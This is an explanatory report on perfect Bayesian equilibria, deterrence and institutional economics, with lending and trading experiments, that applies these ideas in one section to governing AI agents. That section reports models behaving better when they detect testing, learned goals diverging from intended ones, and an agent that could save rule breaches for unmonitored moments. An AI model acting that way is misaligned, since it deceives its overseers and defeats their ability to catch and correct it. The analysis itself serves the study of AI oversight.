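# Institutional equilibria and perfect Bayesian equilibria: how enforcement can sustain cooperation among agents who are not aligned

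## Two explanations of why agreements are kept

Economists and game theorists have two broad explanations of why people, firms or states keep agreements they would otherwise gain by breaking. The first is that each party uses what it has seen to estimate whether the others are likely to keep their word, and acts on that estimate. Game theory's main tool for studying this is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The second is that rules, inspections and penalties make each party better off keeping the agreement, whatever the others are like. This explanation comes from institutional economics, especially the work of Douglass North, an American economic historian who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics. Some AI researchers have recently adopted it as a way to govern AI agents whose aims nobody can fully check.

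Take one exchange. An agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 100 if an inspector catches it. Suppose the inspector catches one breach in twenty. Breaking the rule then costs the agent 5 on average and brings in 10, so a purely self-interested agent breaks it. At one in five the average loss is 20, and the same agent behaves. The switch comes at one in ten, where gain and expected loss balance. In general form:

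p × S ≥ g

This is the *deterrence condition*, where p is the chance that the enforcer catches a breach, S is the total loss that follows, and g is the gain from the breach. S counts everything the agent loses compared with getting away with it, so S is 100 whether the agent hands back its gain of 10 and pays a fine of 90 or keeps the 10 and pays a fine of 100. The enforcer can raise either p or S, and doubling one deters an agent that looks only at averages as much as doubling the other.

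The inequality doesn't depend on the agent's character. An honest agent would comply anyway, and a greedy one complies because cheating has a lower expected payoff, so the inspector doesn't need to know which kind it is dealing with. For this to work, though, the agent must mind losing 100 about ten times as much as it likes gaining 10, and it must have a roughly correct idea of p.

Without an inspector, a partner who deals with the same agent has only her beliefs about it to go on. If she thinks it is honest, she goes ahead, and if she is right, the agreement holds without any checking. She bases her beliefs on the agent's past conduct or on what it has chosen to show her. The agent knows this, so an opportunistic agent has a strong incentive to look honest.

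### How a perfect Bayesian equilibrium works

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. For example, a buyer who vows to ruin herself in court over a late parcel may frighten a supplier into delivering on time. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because the parcel always arrives on time, so the buyer never has to act on her vow. Game theorists therefore added the requirement that every move be the best one from the point at which the player makes it, including points that play never reaches, which rules out such threats. But a player can only choose the best move if she knows which point the game has reached, and she doesn't know this when others are hiding something.

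Players hide their *type*, meaning whatever a player privately knows about itself, such as whether it is honest or opportunistic. Theorists treat types as if chance assigned them at the start with probabilities that everyone knows, called the shared *prior*. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) models chance as a player called Nature, which has no goals. As players watch each other move, they revise the prior by *Bayes' rule*. To find how likely a type is after a certain move, they divide the probability that this type occurs and makes the move by the total probability of that move across all types.

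An invented example shows how the parts work together. Half of all suppliers are honest and half are opportunistic. The supplier moves first and either shows its accounts or keeps them closed. The buyer then either orders or refuses. Ordering from an honest supplier earns her 2, ordering from an opportunistic one costs her 8, and refusing earns her 0. Either type of supplier earns 10 from an order. Showing accounts costs an honest supplier 1, but an opportunistic supplier has to forge them, which costs it 6.

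On the prior alone, the buyer expects to lose 3 per order, so she refuses. Ordering makes sense only if she is at least 80% sure that the supplier is honest. Suppose that only honest suppliers showed their accounts. She would then order from everyone who did, and an opportunist could spend 6 to forge a set and collect 10, so this can't be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that every opportunist forged accounts. She would then learn nothing from seeing accounts, so she would refuse to order, and no supplier would bother to show any.

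The game settles in between. Honest suppliers always show their accounts, opportunists forge theirs one time in four, and the buyer orders three times in five when she sees accounts and never when she doesn't. Bayes' rule gives her belief on seeing accounts:

P(honest | accounts shown) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) = 0.8

At 0.8 she is indifferent between ordering and refusing, so ordering with probability 0.6 is as good as any other choice. An opportunist who forges expects 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0, the same as from staying closed, so it has no reason to change how often it forges. An honest supplier expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so it keeps showing.

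In a game with hidden information, a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (PBE) is a set of strategies and beliefs such that each move is best given the beliefs and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The qualification "wherever it applies" matters because Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event of probability zero. The same market has another PBE in which no supplier ever shows its accounts, because the buyer would take them for forgeries and refuse. Since no supplier shows its accounts, her suspicion is never tested. Cooperation that depends on beliefs can therefore fail to start even when half the suppliers are honest and would gladly prove it. Much of the technical work on PBE has concerned which beliefs to allow after events of probability zero. As Konicki and colleagues recount it, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a strict test that is hard to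 verify. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole introduced the name "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for something weaker and showed how to construct it for a restricted class of games. In 2011 Giacomo Bonanno gave a general version that ranks the possible histories of a game by plausibility.

### What the concept assumes

Theorists developed the PBE for games with hidden information, although people often describe it as assuming full information. A buyer who could see the supplier's type would not need Bayes' rule to infer it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) reports an experiment in which one language model proposes trades and another approves or rejects them, sometimes after an audit. The paper contrasts its result with a classical PBE "rooted in absolute agent rationality and full information". The full-information part is mistaken, and the PBE applies to the paper's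 own model, where the proposer knows a private fact and the validator sees only the proposal and the claims attached to it.

They are closer to being right about rationality. A PBE requires every player to know the game, including the payoffs of each type. Players must also start from the same prior, revise it by Bayes' rule, and choose a best reply at every point. These demands are heavy, and small errors can be costly. Suppose forging actually costs 4 but the buyer still thinks it costs 6. She keeps ordering three times in five, so forging now earns an opportunist 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, and every opportunist forges. Her belief on seeing accounts should drop to one half, but she doesn't know that, and she loses 3 on average with each order. Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. Konicki and colleagues treat a practical, scalable method for arbitrary games as an open problem, and their proof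 that their own algorithm is correct covers only two-player games with directly opposed interests.

If the inspector from the first example works in the suppliers' market, catching one bad delivery in ten with 100 at stake, a supplier who cheats can expect to lose 10. Cheating can't gain the supplier more than that, because the whole order is worth only 10, so both types deliver sound goods. The buyer earns 2 whichever type she meets, so she doesn't need to see any accounts, and her calculation no longer depends on the prior of one half.

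She does have to believe in the inspector. The inspector also has to want to inspect, which isn't guaranteed when everybody is complying and inspections cost money (game theorists study this problem as the *inspection game*). If the inspector is added as a third player, the new arrangement may well be a PBE of the larger game. The same mathematics can therefore describe both explanations, but conduct in the first market depends on a belief about the supplier's motives, while in the second it depends on a belief about what happens to cheats.

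### North's account of institutions

North (1991), in *Institutions*, started from the observation that cooperation needs little help when the same few people deal with each other repeatedly and each knows how the others have behaved. Cooperation becomes hard to sustain when people meet only once, when there are many of them, or when they don't know each other's record. Most modern trade takes place under these harder conditions. North argued that institutions make such trade possible, and defined them as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction".

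Some of these constraints are formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and others are informal, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. North's Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), added a further component, how a society enforces them. *Enforcement* means detecting breaches of a rule and attaching consequences to them. It belongs in the definition because two countries with identical statutes have different institutions if only one of them checks for breaches. North described a working institution as raising the benefits of cooperating or the costs of defecting, which is very close to the deterrence condition.

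North uses *transaction costs* to mean the costs of specifying what the parties are exchanging and of enforcing the agreement afterwards. With John Wallis, he estimated that the part of these costs that passes through markets (banking, insurance, wholesale trade and the like) rose from 25% of the gross national product of the United States in 1870 to 45% in 1970. He also described trade where the supporting institutions are weak. In the *suq*, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, nobody publishes prices, weights and measures are only partly standard, and traders make money by knowing more than the other party. Buyers and sellers respond by trying to turn strangers into regular partners. Knowing the other party does sustain cooperation, but each new relationship takes a lot of haggling to build.

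North argued that those with the bargaining power to write formal rules write them to serve themselves, and that a framework that rewards piracy will produce pirates. This is nearly the opposite of the view sometimes attributed to him, that societies get the institutions they need. He also doubted that people reason as economic theory assumes. He argued that they mostly act on incomplete information and on mental models that are often wrong, and that the feedback they get is usually too weak to correct those models. He allowed that the assumption of rational choice may fit highly developed markets, but called it "patently false" under real uncertainty.

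These doubts count more against the PBE than against institutions, because a supplier facing the inspector has only one comparison to make, while a buyer in the market without him has to compute a whole equilibrium. But they also apply to deterrence, since an agent with a mistaken idea of p will misjudge the deterrence condition just as the buyer misjudged the forgers. North himself concluded that successful reform has to change people's beliefs as well as the rules, and that formal rules get their legitimacy from informal norms. He used this to explain why countries that copied the laws of rich market economies got such different results.

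### What "institutional equilibrium" means

The phrase has had several uses. Shepsle (1983), in *Institutional Equilibrium and Equilibrium Institutions*, an essay that its author, a political scientist, later cites as of 1986, put two of the ideas into its title. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, explains the pair in retrospect. An *institutional equilibrium* (he also calls it structure-induced) is the conduct that results once a body of rules is in place. An *equilibrium institution* is a body of rules that itself lasts, because those who could change it don't wish to. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, illustrates the first with an election: under majority rule, two candidates who only want to win both adopt the position of the voter in the middle. (Whether an institution is at bottom a set of rules or just a settled way of acting is a dispute of its own.)

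A different sense of "institutional equilibrium" comes from the economist Masahiko Aoki. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies his sense to the governance of AI, and stresses that shared expectations about how others behave under a given rule shape what each agent believes and does. Bańka and Chudziak use the phrase for something more mechanical, an equilibrium that depends on *bounded verification* and a policy of rejecting doubtful proposals that come without checkable claims. Bounded verification is checking that is partial, costly or fallible, such as auditing one case in ten.

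Their sense of the term is the closest fit for comparing medieval fairs with language models that are fined. An institutional equilibrium in this sense is stable conduct in which rules, checks and penalties make compliance each party's best choice, and the parties need to know little about one another's motives. It is not a standard solution concept, and no textbook theorem guarantees that one exists. Unlike Shepsle's first sense, it does not assume that the parties obey the rules, and enforcers, too, must find it worthwhile to do their part.

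### The dispute over AI

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) defines AI alignment as the research programme of making AI systems behave in accordance with the intentions, preferences and values of their designers and of the people they affect. A system that behaves this way only to avoid a penalty could satisfy that definition. To distinguish the two explanations, this report uses a narrower meaning, in which an agent is *aligned* when its own aims agree with those of the people it acts for. Under this meaning, a thief who passes by a shop only because it is guarded is deterred but not aligned with the shopkeeper.

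The case for institutions begins with doubts about producing alignment in the narrow sense. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they rate highly. The ratings assess only what the model does in training, so it may learn an aim that just happens to coincide with the intended one there. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

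One argument is that if aims are that hard to inspect, designers should work on the agent's surroundings instead. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, borrows a principle from institutional economics that an institution changes an agent's costs and leaves its preferences alone. A property right, for example, makes theft more costly than trade without making anyone less greedy. Chai applies this inside a single AI system, whose modules would compete for computing resources under rules that make misbehaviour costly to the module responsible. Pierucci and colleagues apply it between agents. They propose a *governance graph*, a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost and how evidence is recorded. They want to know which environments make compliance an agent's best response. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026),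 argues that this makes the problem smaller, because the designer has to find and validate one incentive structure that works on all the agents rather than reshape each agent's preferences.

One can accept most of this and still hold that enforcement is no substitute for aligned aims. Rules cover the cases that somebody foresaw, whereas an agent that wants what its principal wants also has a reason to act well in the others. Chai concedes that institutional design leaves novel situations and deliberate attacks to case-by-case correction, and that it does not determine which values to build in. It can also lead to a stable but useless state, such as one where every module gives bland, noncommittal answers because they have the least downside for it.

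The deterrence condition also has weak points when the agent is capable. Pierucci and colleagues collect evidence that models can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test, and treat this as a reason to monitor agents while they work. But an agent that can tell when it is being monitored can save its breaches for when it isn't, and for those breaches p is close to zero. S depends on the agent's aims, because a fine deters only an agent that wants something the enforcer can take away, and a given AI system may not. If it doesn't, S is zero and no amount of inspection will satisfy the inequality.

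Bańka and Chudziak's experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart in practice. Their trading agent, run on OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, gained V when a proposal went through. If an audit caught it breaching the limits, it lost that V and a further penalty L, so S = V + L. In the condition meant to tempt the agent, V was 2, L was 1, and audits took place 30% of the time. The expected loss from cheating, p × S, was therefore at most 0.9, so cheating was worth it for a gain of 2, leaving aside the effort of writing explanations. Yet only 0.4% of the proposals that the validator approved broke the limits. Bańka and Chudziak take this as evidence that audits restrain a strategic agent. Given these payoffs, though, much of the restraint seems to have come from something else, perhaps the validator's rule of rejecting doubtful proposals that lacked checkable claims, or habits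 from GPT-4.1's training. Bańka and Chudziak list the model's alignment training among the things that could change their results.

Chai and Pierucci et al. both present institutions as a complement to that training, not a replacement for it, and Chai adds that human oversight has to be permanent. So the disagreement is about how far enforcement can be relied on when an agent's training has failed and nobody has noticed. That depends on how large g can get for such an agent, and on whether anyone can keep p × S above g.

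## A lending game in which cooperation rests on beliefs

Cooperation that depends on beliefs is easiest to study in games without an inspector. In the 1980s, two economists ran such a game, about lending, in a laboratory to test a theory that grew out of a puzzle about the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns more than 1 and the other makes a loss.

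Suppose two players both know that they will play exactly 100 rounds together. In round 100, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and there is no later round in which to be punished for it, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, so nothing they do then can affect round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round. It works for any known number of rounds, and it would apply equally to rival states that could foresee the last round of an agreement.

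People don't play like this. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) cited many experiments in which both players commonly cooperated for at least some time and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. They wanted to know whether rational, self-interested players could do the same.

### How a small doubt restores cooperation

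Their answer was to make one player, Column, slightly unsure about the other, Row. Column thinks there is a small chance, d, that Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Otherwise Row is an ordinary selfish player. Kreps and colleagues solved this game with sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson had proposed and which is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE).

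If a selfish Row defects after Column has cooperated, he reveals that he is selfish, since a tit-for-tat player would never do that. It is then common knowledge that both players are selfish, so backward induction applies and Row earns nothing more. Defecting therefore benefits him for one round at most.

If Row cooperates, Column remains unsure whether he is selfish or a real tit-for-tat player. She can then do well by cooperating until he first defects. This earns her 1 in every remaining round against a real tit-for-tat player, and gives her at most one bad round against a selfish Row. Her expected earnings therefore grow with the number of rounds left. If Row imitates tit-for-tat, his earnings stay within a fixed amount of hers. With enough rounds left, he therefore gains more by imitating tit-for-tat than by one successful defection.

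If a lone defector earns a and the player he exploits earns b (a negative number), a selfish Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2d)/d rounds remain. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and a doubt d of 10%, that is 72 rounds. With a doubt of 1%, it is 702. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the game, so with a 1% doubt Row would still imitate tit-for-tat through more than nine-tenths of a game of ten thousand rounds. These figures are very conservative. Kreps and colleagues remark that if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, their bound would still allow for defections in ten rounds, when there should be only one such round.

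The doubt doesn't have to be correct, and Column doesn't even have to hold it. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Row is selfish and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure she knows. He imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she earns more that way.

Only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. Suppose Column instead suspects that Row enjoys cooperating when Column cooperates too, while everyone knows that Column is selfish. Then both players defect throughout. If each player has this suspicion about the other, long cooperation becomes possible again, but there are also equilibria without it.

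### Working out the lending game

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, applied the idea to a game that is easier to solve. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender either makes a loan or refuses, and after a loan the borrower either repays or defaults. Every lender sees the outcomes of all earlier rounds. Most borrowers are opportunists, who earn most by defaulting, but a known share are honest, meaning their payoffs make them prefer to repay.

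*Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt 1994), a doctoral thesis that reanalysed the experiment, gives the payoffs for the version in which 33% of borrowers were honest. The payoffs are in "francs", which the subjects later exchanged for dollars. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, loses 100 if the borrower defaults, and gets 10 for refusing to lend. An opportunistic borrower gets 150 for defaulting, 60 for repaying, and 10 if he receives no loan.

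The calculation starts at the end. In round 8 an opportunist who gets a loan always defaults. If h is the lender's belief that the borrower is honest, lending pays when

40h − 100(1 − h) ≥ 10

which gives h ≥ 11/14, or about 0.79. A lender in any other round faces the same payoffs, so she too needs a chance of repayment of at least 11/14. But in earlier rounds some of the repayments come from opportunists, so she can be much less sure that the borrower is honest.

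Take round 7, with a belief below 0.79. If opportunists always repaid here, repayment would carry no information, the last lender would refuse, and repaying would have been pointless. If they always defaulted, repayment would prove honesty, and an opportunist would gain by repaying once and defaulting on the bigger prize in round 8. So opportunists repay some of the time, just often enough that a repayment lifts the next lender's belief to 11/14. By Bayes' rule that belief is h divided by the total chance of repayment, which makes the total chance h ÷ (11/14). The lender in round 7 needs this to be at least 11/14 as well, so she lends if

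h ≥ (11/14)² ≈ 0.62

Each earlier round multiplies the threshold by another 11/14. A lender needs to be 79% sure of the borrower in the last round but only (11/14)⁸, or about 15%, sure in round 1.

With 33% honest borrowers, the whole game looks like this, provided that the borrower has received and repaid every earlier loan:

| Round | Belief needed to lend | Lender's actual belief | Chance she lends | Chance an opportunist repays |
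|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 64% | 0% |

In the first three rounds, honest and opportunistic borrowers behave identically, so the lenders learn nothing. In round 4 the opportunist starts to default at random, because a 0.33 belief that the borrower is honest would no longer be enough for the round 5 lender to lend. From then on, each repayment raises that belief just enough to make the next lender indifferent between lending and refusing, and she lends with probability 9/14 (about 64%).

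The fraction 9/14 comes from the borrower's payoffs. Defaulting earns him 90 more than repaying, and the next loan is worth 140 more to him than a refusal (150 against 10), so a 9 in 14 chance of that 140 is worth exactly 90. In the deterrence condition, p is 1 because every later lender sees a default, and S, the expected loss of future loans, equals g. In round 8 there are no future loans, so S is zero.

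Lenders punish a default by refusing the next loan. The next lender knows that a borrower who has defaulted is an opportunist with nothing left to protect, and she would rather have 10 than lose 100. The arrangement is therefore self-enforcing. It holds without an outside enforcer because everyone who takes part, including the lenders who punish, does best by playing their part.

### What the subjects did

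Camerer and Weigelt ran three sessions with 33% honest borrowers and three with 10%, and told the subjects the percentage. After many repetitions of the eight-round game, the subjects played roughly as predicted. Lending was common in the early rounds, and the default rate rose almost without interruption towards the end in every design. But opportunists repaid more often and until later in the game than predicted, and lenders occasionally lent to borrowers who had already defaulted.

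Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a *homemade prior*, a belief subjects may have brought with them that some of the people paid to be opportunists would behave honestly anyway. To measure it, they found the first round with a substantial number of defaults and calculated what initial belief would have made it right to start defaulting then. The estimate was close to 17% in both designs. They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, where the theory without homemade priors predicts no lending, and 17% again fitted best.

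The agreement across designs is limited evidence because each estimate used only a small part of the data. Schmidt estimated the homemade prior again from all eight rounds, leaving out the first third of each session as practice. Allowing for some random errors in play, he got 7% for the sessions with 33% honest borrowers, 19% for those with 10%, and 20% for those with none. Estimates for single sessions ranged from 7% to 55%. So the subjects probably did bring some trust with them, as the sessions without honest borrowers suggest, but not a fixed amount that would carry over to a new setting. The theory also fits the data poorly without that trust. When Schmidt set the homemade prior to zero for the sessions without honest borrowers, his best-fitting model made every decision equally likely to go either way.

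Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, found a more serious problem. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, their subjects behaved much as the earlier ones had. Ochs and Neral then reduced what an opportunist earned by defaulting. The theory predicts that borrowers will repay as often as before and that lenders will lend less often, even though defaulting is less tempting. The borrower's chance of repaying has to keep lenders indifferent, so it depends only on the lenders' payoffs, which didn't change. The lenders' chance of lending has to keep the borrower indifferent, so it falls when defaulting pays less. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, for example, the chance of lending would drop from 64% to 44%.

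The subjects responded to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicted, and homemade priors of the kind that Camerer and Weigelt proposed couldn't explain the discrepancy. Schmidt's model fit the new data only with a homemade prior of 30%, compared with 6% for the sessions with the old payoffs. This would happen if people simply trusted more, or repaid more, when there was less to gain by cheating. The differences in design (six rounds instead of eight, and the same lender throughout) can't explain the result, because Ochs and Neral compared their own sessions with each other.

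The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is more favorable to the theory. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of how their subjects played. Together, the experiments support the broad pattern of early cooperation and late betrayal much better than they support the exact mixing of strategies that produces it in theory.

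### How much depends on the starting belief

The lending game needs a shared prior, and small changes in that prior can greatly change how much lending occurs. With the payoffs above and a prior of 0.14, no lender ever lends. At 0.15, a difference of one borrower in a hundred, the first lender lends for certain and an average sequence has two loans. A similar jump occurs between 0.29 and 0.30. At 0.29, opportunists may default as early as round 3, the fourth loan is not certain, and the average is 4.2 loans. At 0.30, the first four lenders all lend for certain, and the average is about five loans.

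A homemade prior has a similar effect. If lenders think that 17% of the supposed opportunists will act honestly, their starting belief rises from 0.33 to about 0.44. Random default then begins in round 5 instead of round 4, and an opportunist defaults in round 5 15% of the time instead of 35%. An observer who knew every payoff and the official share of honest borrowers would still mispredict when default begins unless they also knew the lenders' private beliefs.

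A mistaken prior hurts the lenders most. Suppose everyone plays as if 33% of borrowers were honest, but the true figure is 10%. The early lenders don't notice the error because every borrower repays. By the last round, the lender believes a borrower with seven repayments is 79% likely to be honest, but the true chance is 45%. If she lends, she loses about 37 on average, when she could have had 10 by refusing. Her arithmetic is correct and each repayment is evidence of honesty, but she started from the wrong prior.

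Players must also update their beliefs correctly, which depends on what they think a default means. In the standard calculation, a single default proves that the borrower is an opportunist. But a payment might also fail to arrive, in Schmidt's example, because the borrower forgot it or the post lost it. If lenders allow for such accidents, a good reputation can survive one default. In an illustration based on his estimates, about one action in twenty goes wrong by accident, and a default in round 1 reduces the lender's belief from about 0.44 to 0.26. The next lender still intends to lend 29% of the time, whereas in the standard game she never would. More accidents don't always lead to more leniency, however. Once people think that more than about one action in seven goes wrong by accident, an opportunist no longer has any reason to repay in round 7, since the last lender might refuse him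 by mistake.

The borrower and the lenders also have to know when the game ends, or they can't tell which threshold applies in which round. This requirement differs from the other two because relaxing it can help cooperation, which would fail without honest types because the end is known. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible, even with no honest or tit-for-tat types.

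### Learning without calculating, and without an enforcer

Subjects seem to have moved towards the equilibrium by playing, so it would be unfair to reject the theory because nobody in a laboratory works out powers of 11/14. Camerer and Weigelt conjectured that their subjects were still learning in the first third of each session, and left those rounds out of their main analysis. Schmidt's estimates are consistent with this conjecture. In the sessions with 33% honest borrowers, the model with homemade priors had to treat 30% of decisions as random in the first third, 18% in the middle third and 12% in the last. However, the subjects played the same game dozens of times and saw the results immediately, which few borrowers or lenders outside a laboratory can do.

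Learning can occur without a reputation model. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, without anyone calculating anything. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors exploited and eliminated the cooperators. Nachbar also argued that cooperation did so well in Robert Axelrod's best-known simulation of this kind because Axelrod had restricted the set of available strategies. Learning can replace much of the reasoning that the theory requires, but in a game with a known end it may only postpone the unravelling of cooperation.

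The arrangement also saves money, because nobody pays for an inspector or a court. No one has to make sure that an enforcer does its work, and people only have to check whether the borrower repaid. Somebody has to keep an accurate record and show it to every lender, as the experimenters did here, but that is usually cheaper than investigating borrowers one by one.

Honest borrowers bear much of the remaining loss. From round 5 onwards, a lender refuses 36% of the time even when the borrower's record is spotless. After one refusal all later lenders refuse too, because their belief about the borrower stays the same while the threshold for lending keeps rising. An honest borrower therefore gets all eight loans only 17% of the time. Across all borrowers, the average is about five loans out of eight. An enforcer who could guarantee repayment would restore the other three. Each loan that an opportunist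 repays leaves him and the lender together 80 francs better off than a refusal would, so if a loan is worth as much to an honest borrower, the three missing loans are worth about 240 francs. Lenders and borrowers would therefore do better to pay an enforcer than to rely on reputation only if the fee for all eight rounds was less than about 240 francs, or about 30 francs a round.

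## Random traders in a market with strict rules

A lender in Camerer and Weigelt's game had to start with the right belief about the borrower and revise it after every round. North doubted that people reason as economic theory assumes. In 1993 the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment with traders that didn't reason at all. The traders were computer programs that picked their prices at random, with no memory, no strategy and no beliefs about each other. They still captured almost all the gains available from trade, as long as the software stopped them from trading at a loss.

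### The auction and the three groups of traders

The experiment used a *double auction*. Buyers call out prices they would pay (bids), sellers call out prices they would accept (asks), and a trade takes place as soon as a bid reaches an ask. Cliff (2021), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, describes this as the mechanism used in most major financial markets.

In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each seller a private cost, which the seller pays only if it sells a unit, and each buyer a private value, which is what a unit is worth to that buyer. If a seller with a cost of 30 sells to a buyer with a value of 100, their combined gain is 70, and the price determines only how they split it. *Allocative efficiency* is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible.

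The random traders came out of a teaching exercise. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that many people blamed program trading for the 1987 stock market crash, so he set up a course on it at Carnegie Mellon University. Six student buyers and six student sellers first traded by keyboard. Prices soon settled in the low eighties, close to the $82–86 that economic theory predicted. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked their teacher for one to compete against. Sunder and Gode wrote a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. A market of twelve copies reached an efficiency of around 99%, almost identical to the students' efficiency. Gode and Sunder assumed a bug had caused this and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none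 that changed the result.

For the published experiment they ran human sessions first, with each person at a separate terminal, and then replaced the people with programs, as *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) describes. The programs came in two kinds. *Constrained* zero-intelligence traders followed the one-line rule, so they could never trade at a loss. *Unconstrained* ones drew their prices from the whole range, so they might sell below cost or pay more than the unit was worth to them. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the mean efficiency of each group in five markets with different costs and values:

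| Market | Random, unconstrained | Random, constrained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

Across the five markets, banning losses raised the random traders' average from 78% to almost 99%. People averaged just under 98%, and in the fifth market they did worse than the constrained programs.

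### Why the ban does most of the work

In a small example market, three buyers value a unit at 100, 80 and 20, and three sellers have costs of 30, 50 and 90. Each wants to trade one unit. The total gain is largest when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers, which gives 180 − 80 = 100. A single price that matched supply and demand would lie between 50 and 80.

To keep the calculation simple, suppose that one buyer and one seller meet at random instead of trading in an auction. Each names a random price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Otherwise they part, and another random pair meets. This continues until no further trade is possible.

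Without the ban, everyone draws from 0 to 200, so any meeting has a 50% chance of ending in a trade. All six eventually trade, so the total gain is always 200 − 170 = 30. The gain is this low because the buyer who values the unit at 20 and the seller whose cost is 90 both trade when they should stay out.

With the ban, the chance that a meeting ends in a trade depends on who meets:

| | Seller with cost 30 | Seller with cost 50 | Seller with cost 90 |
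|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 100 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Buyer with value 80 | 9.2% | 3.8% | never |
| Buyer with value 20 | never | never | never |

The third buyer can't trade, since no seller may ask for less than 30. The third seller can trade only with the first buyer, and only if she bids over 90 (one time in ten), the seller asks for less than 100 (one time in eleven), and her bid is the higher of the two (half the time), which happens in one meeting in 220. So the four traders who ought to trade do so about 97% of the time, and the average gain is 98.7 out of 100. The ban achieves this without making the traders any cleverer. It excludes the worst trades and makes the less bad ones rare, because the range of prices that would suit both sides is narrow.

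Random meetings would do much worse if a large crowd of traders ought to stay out, and this is where the rules of the auction help. Suppose that a seller has one unit that costs it nothing. One buyer values the unit at 1, and a huge crowd of others value it at β, which is less than 1. All of them bid at random without risking a loss, and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost β, so the right buyer wins only when she bids more than that, which has a probability of 1 − β. The expected efficiency is

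(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

Efficiency is lowest when β is one half, where it equals 75%. If the other buyers value the unit much less than the buyer who values it most, they rarely outbid her, and if they value it nearly as much, little is lost when they do. Sunder reports the same minimum and says it rises to 81% when sellers can name prices too. If the unit went to a random buyer instead of the highest bidder, efficiency could fall close to zero when many buyers have values near zero.

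Traders also need several chances to agree. With only one round of random bids and asks, Sunder puts the floor on efficiency at 50%. Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all outstanding bids and asks after each trade, so the programs kept drawing new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this cancellation and finds that avoiding losses is then not enough to make the market efficient. The ban on loss-making trades therefore needs a suitable auction to produce efficiency. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, attribute the efficiency to the market's rules, "when individuals remain within the confines of these rules".

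### Becker's irrational households

The idea that constraints can produce orderly behaviour without rational choice is older than these experiments. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, Becker (1962) applied it to the *law of demand*, which holds that people buy less of a good when its price goes up. He derived the law from the fact that households can't spend more than they have, whereas textbooks usually derive it from consumers choosing the best bundle of goods they can afford.

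Suppose each household in a town has $100 to spend on bread and milk, and divides it completely at random. If a loaf of bread costs $1, a household can buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and the average is 50. If the price doubles, the most it can buy is 50, so the average falls to 25. The town buys less bread, as the law of demand predicts, although no household has responded to the price. A single household may still buy more bread than before, so the pattern holds only for the town as a whole.

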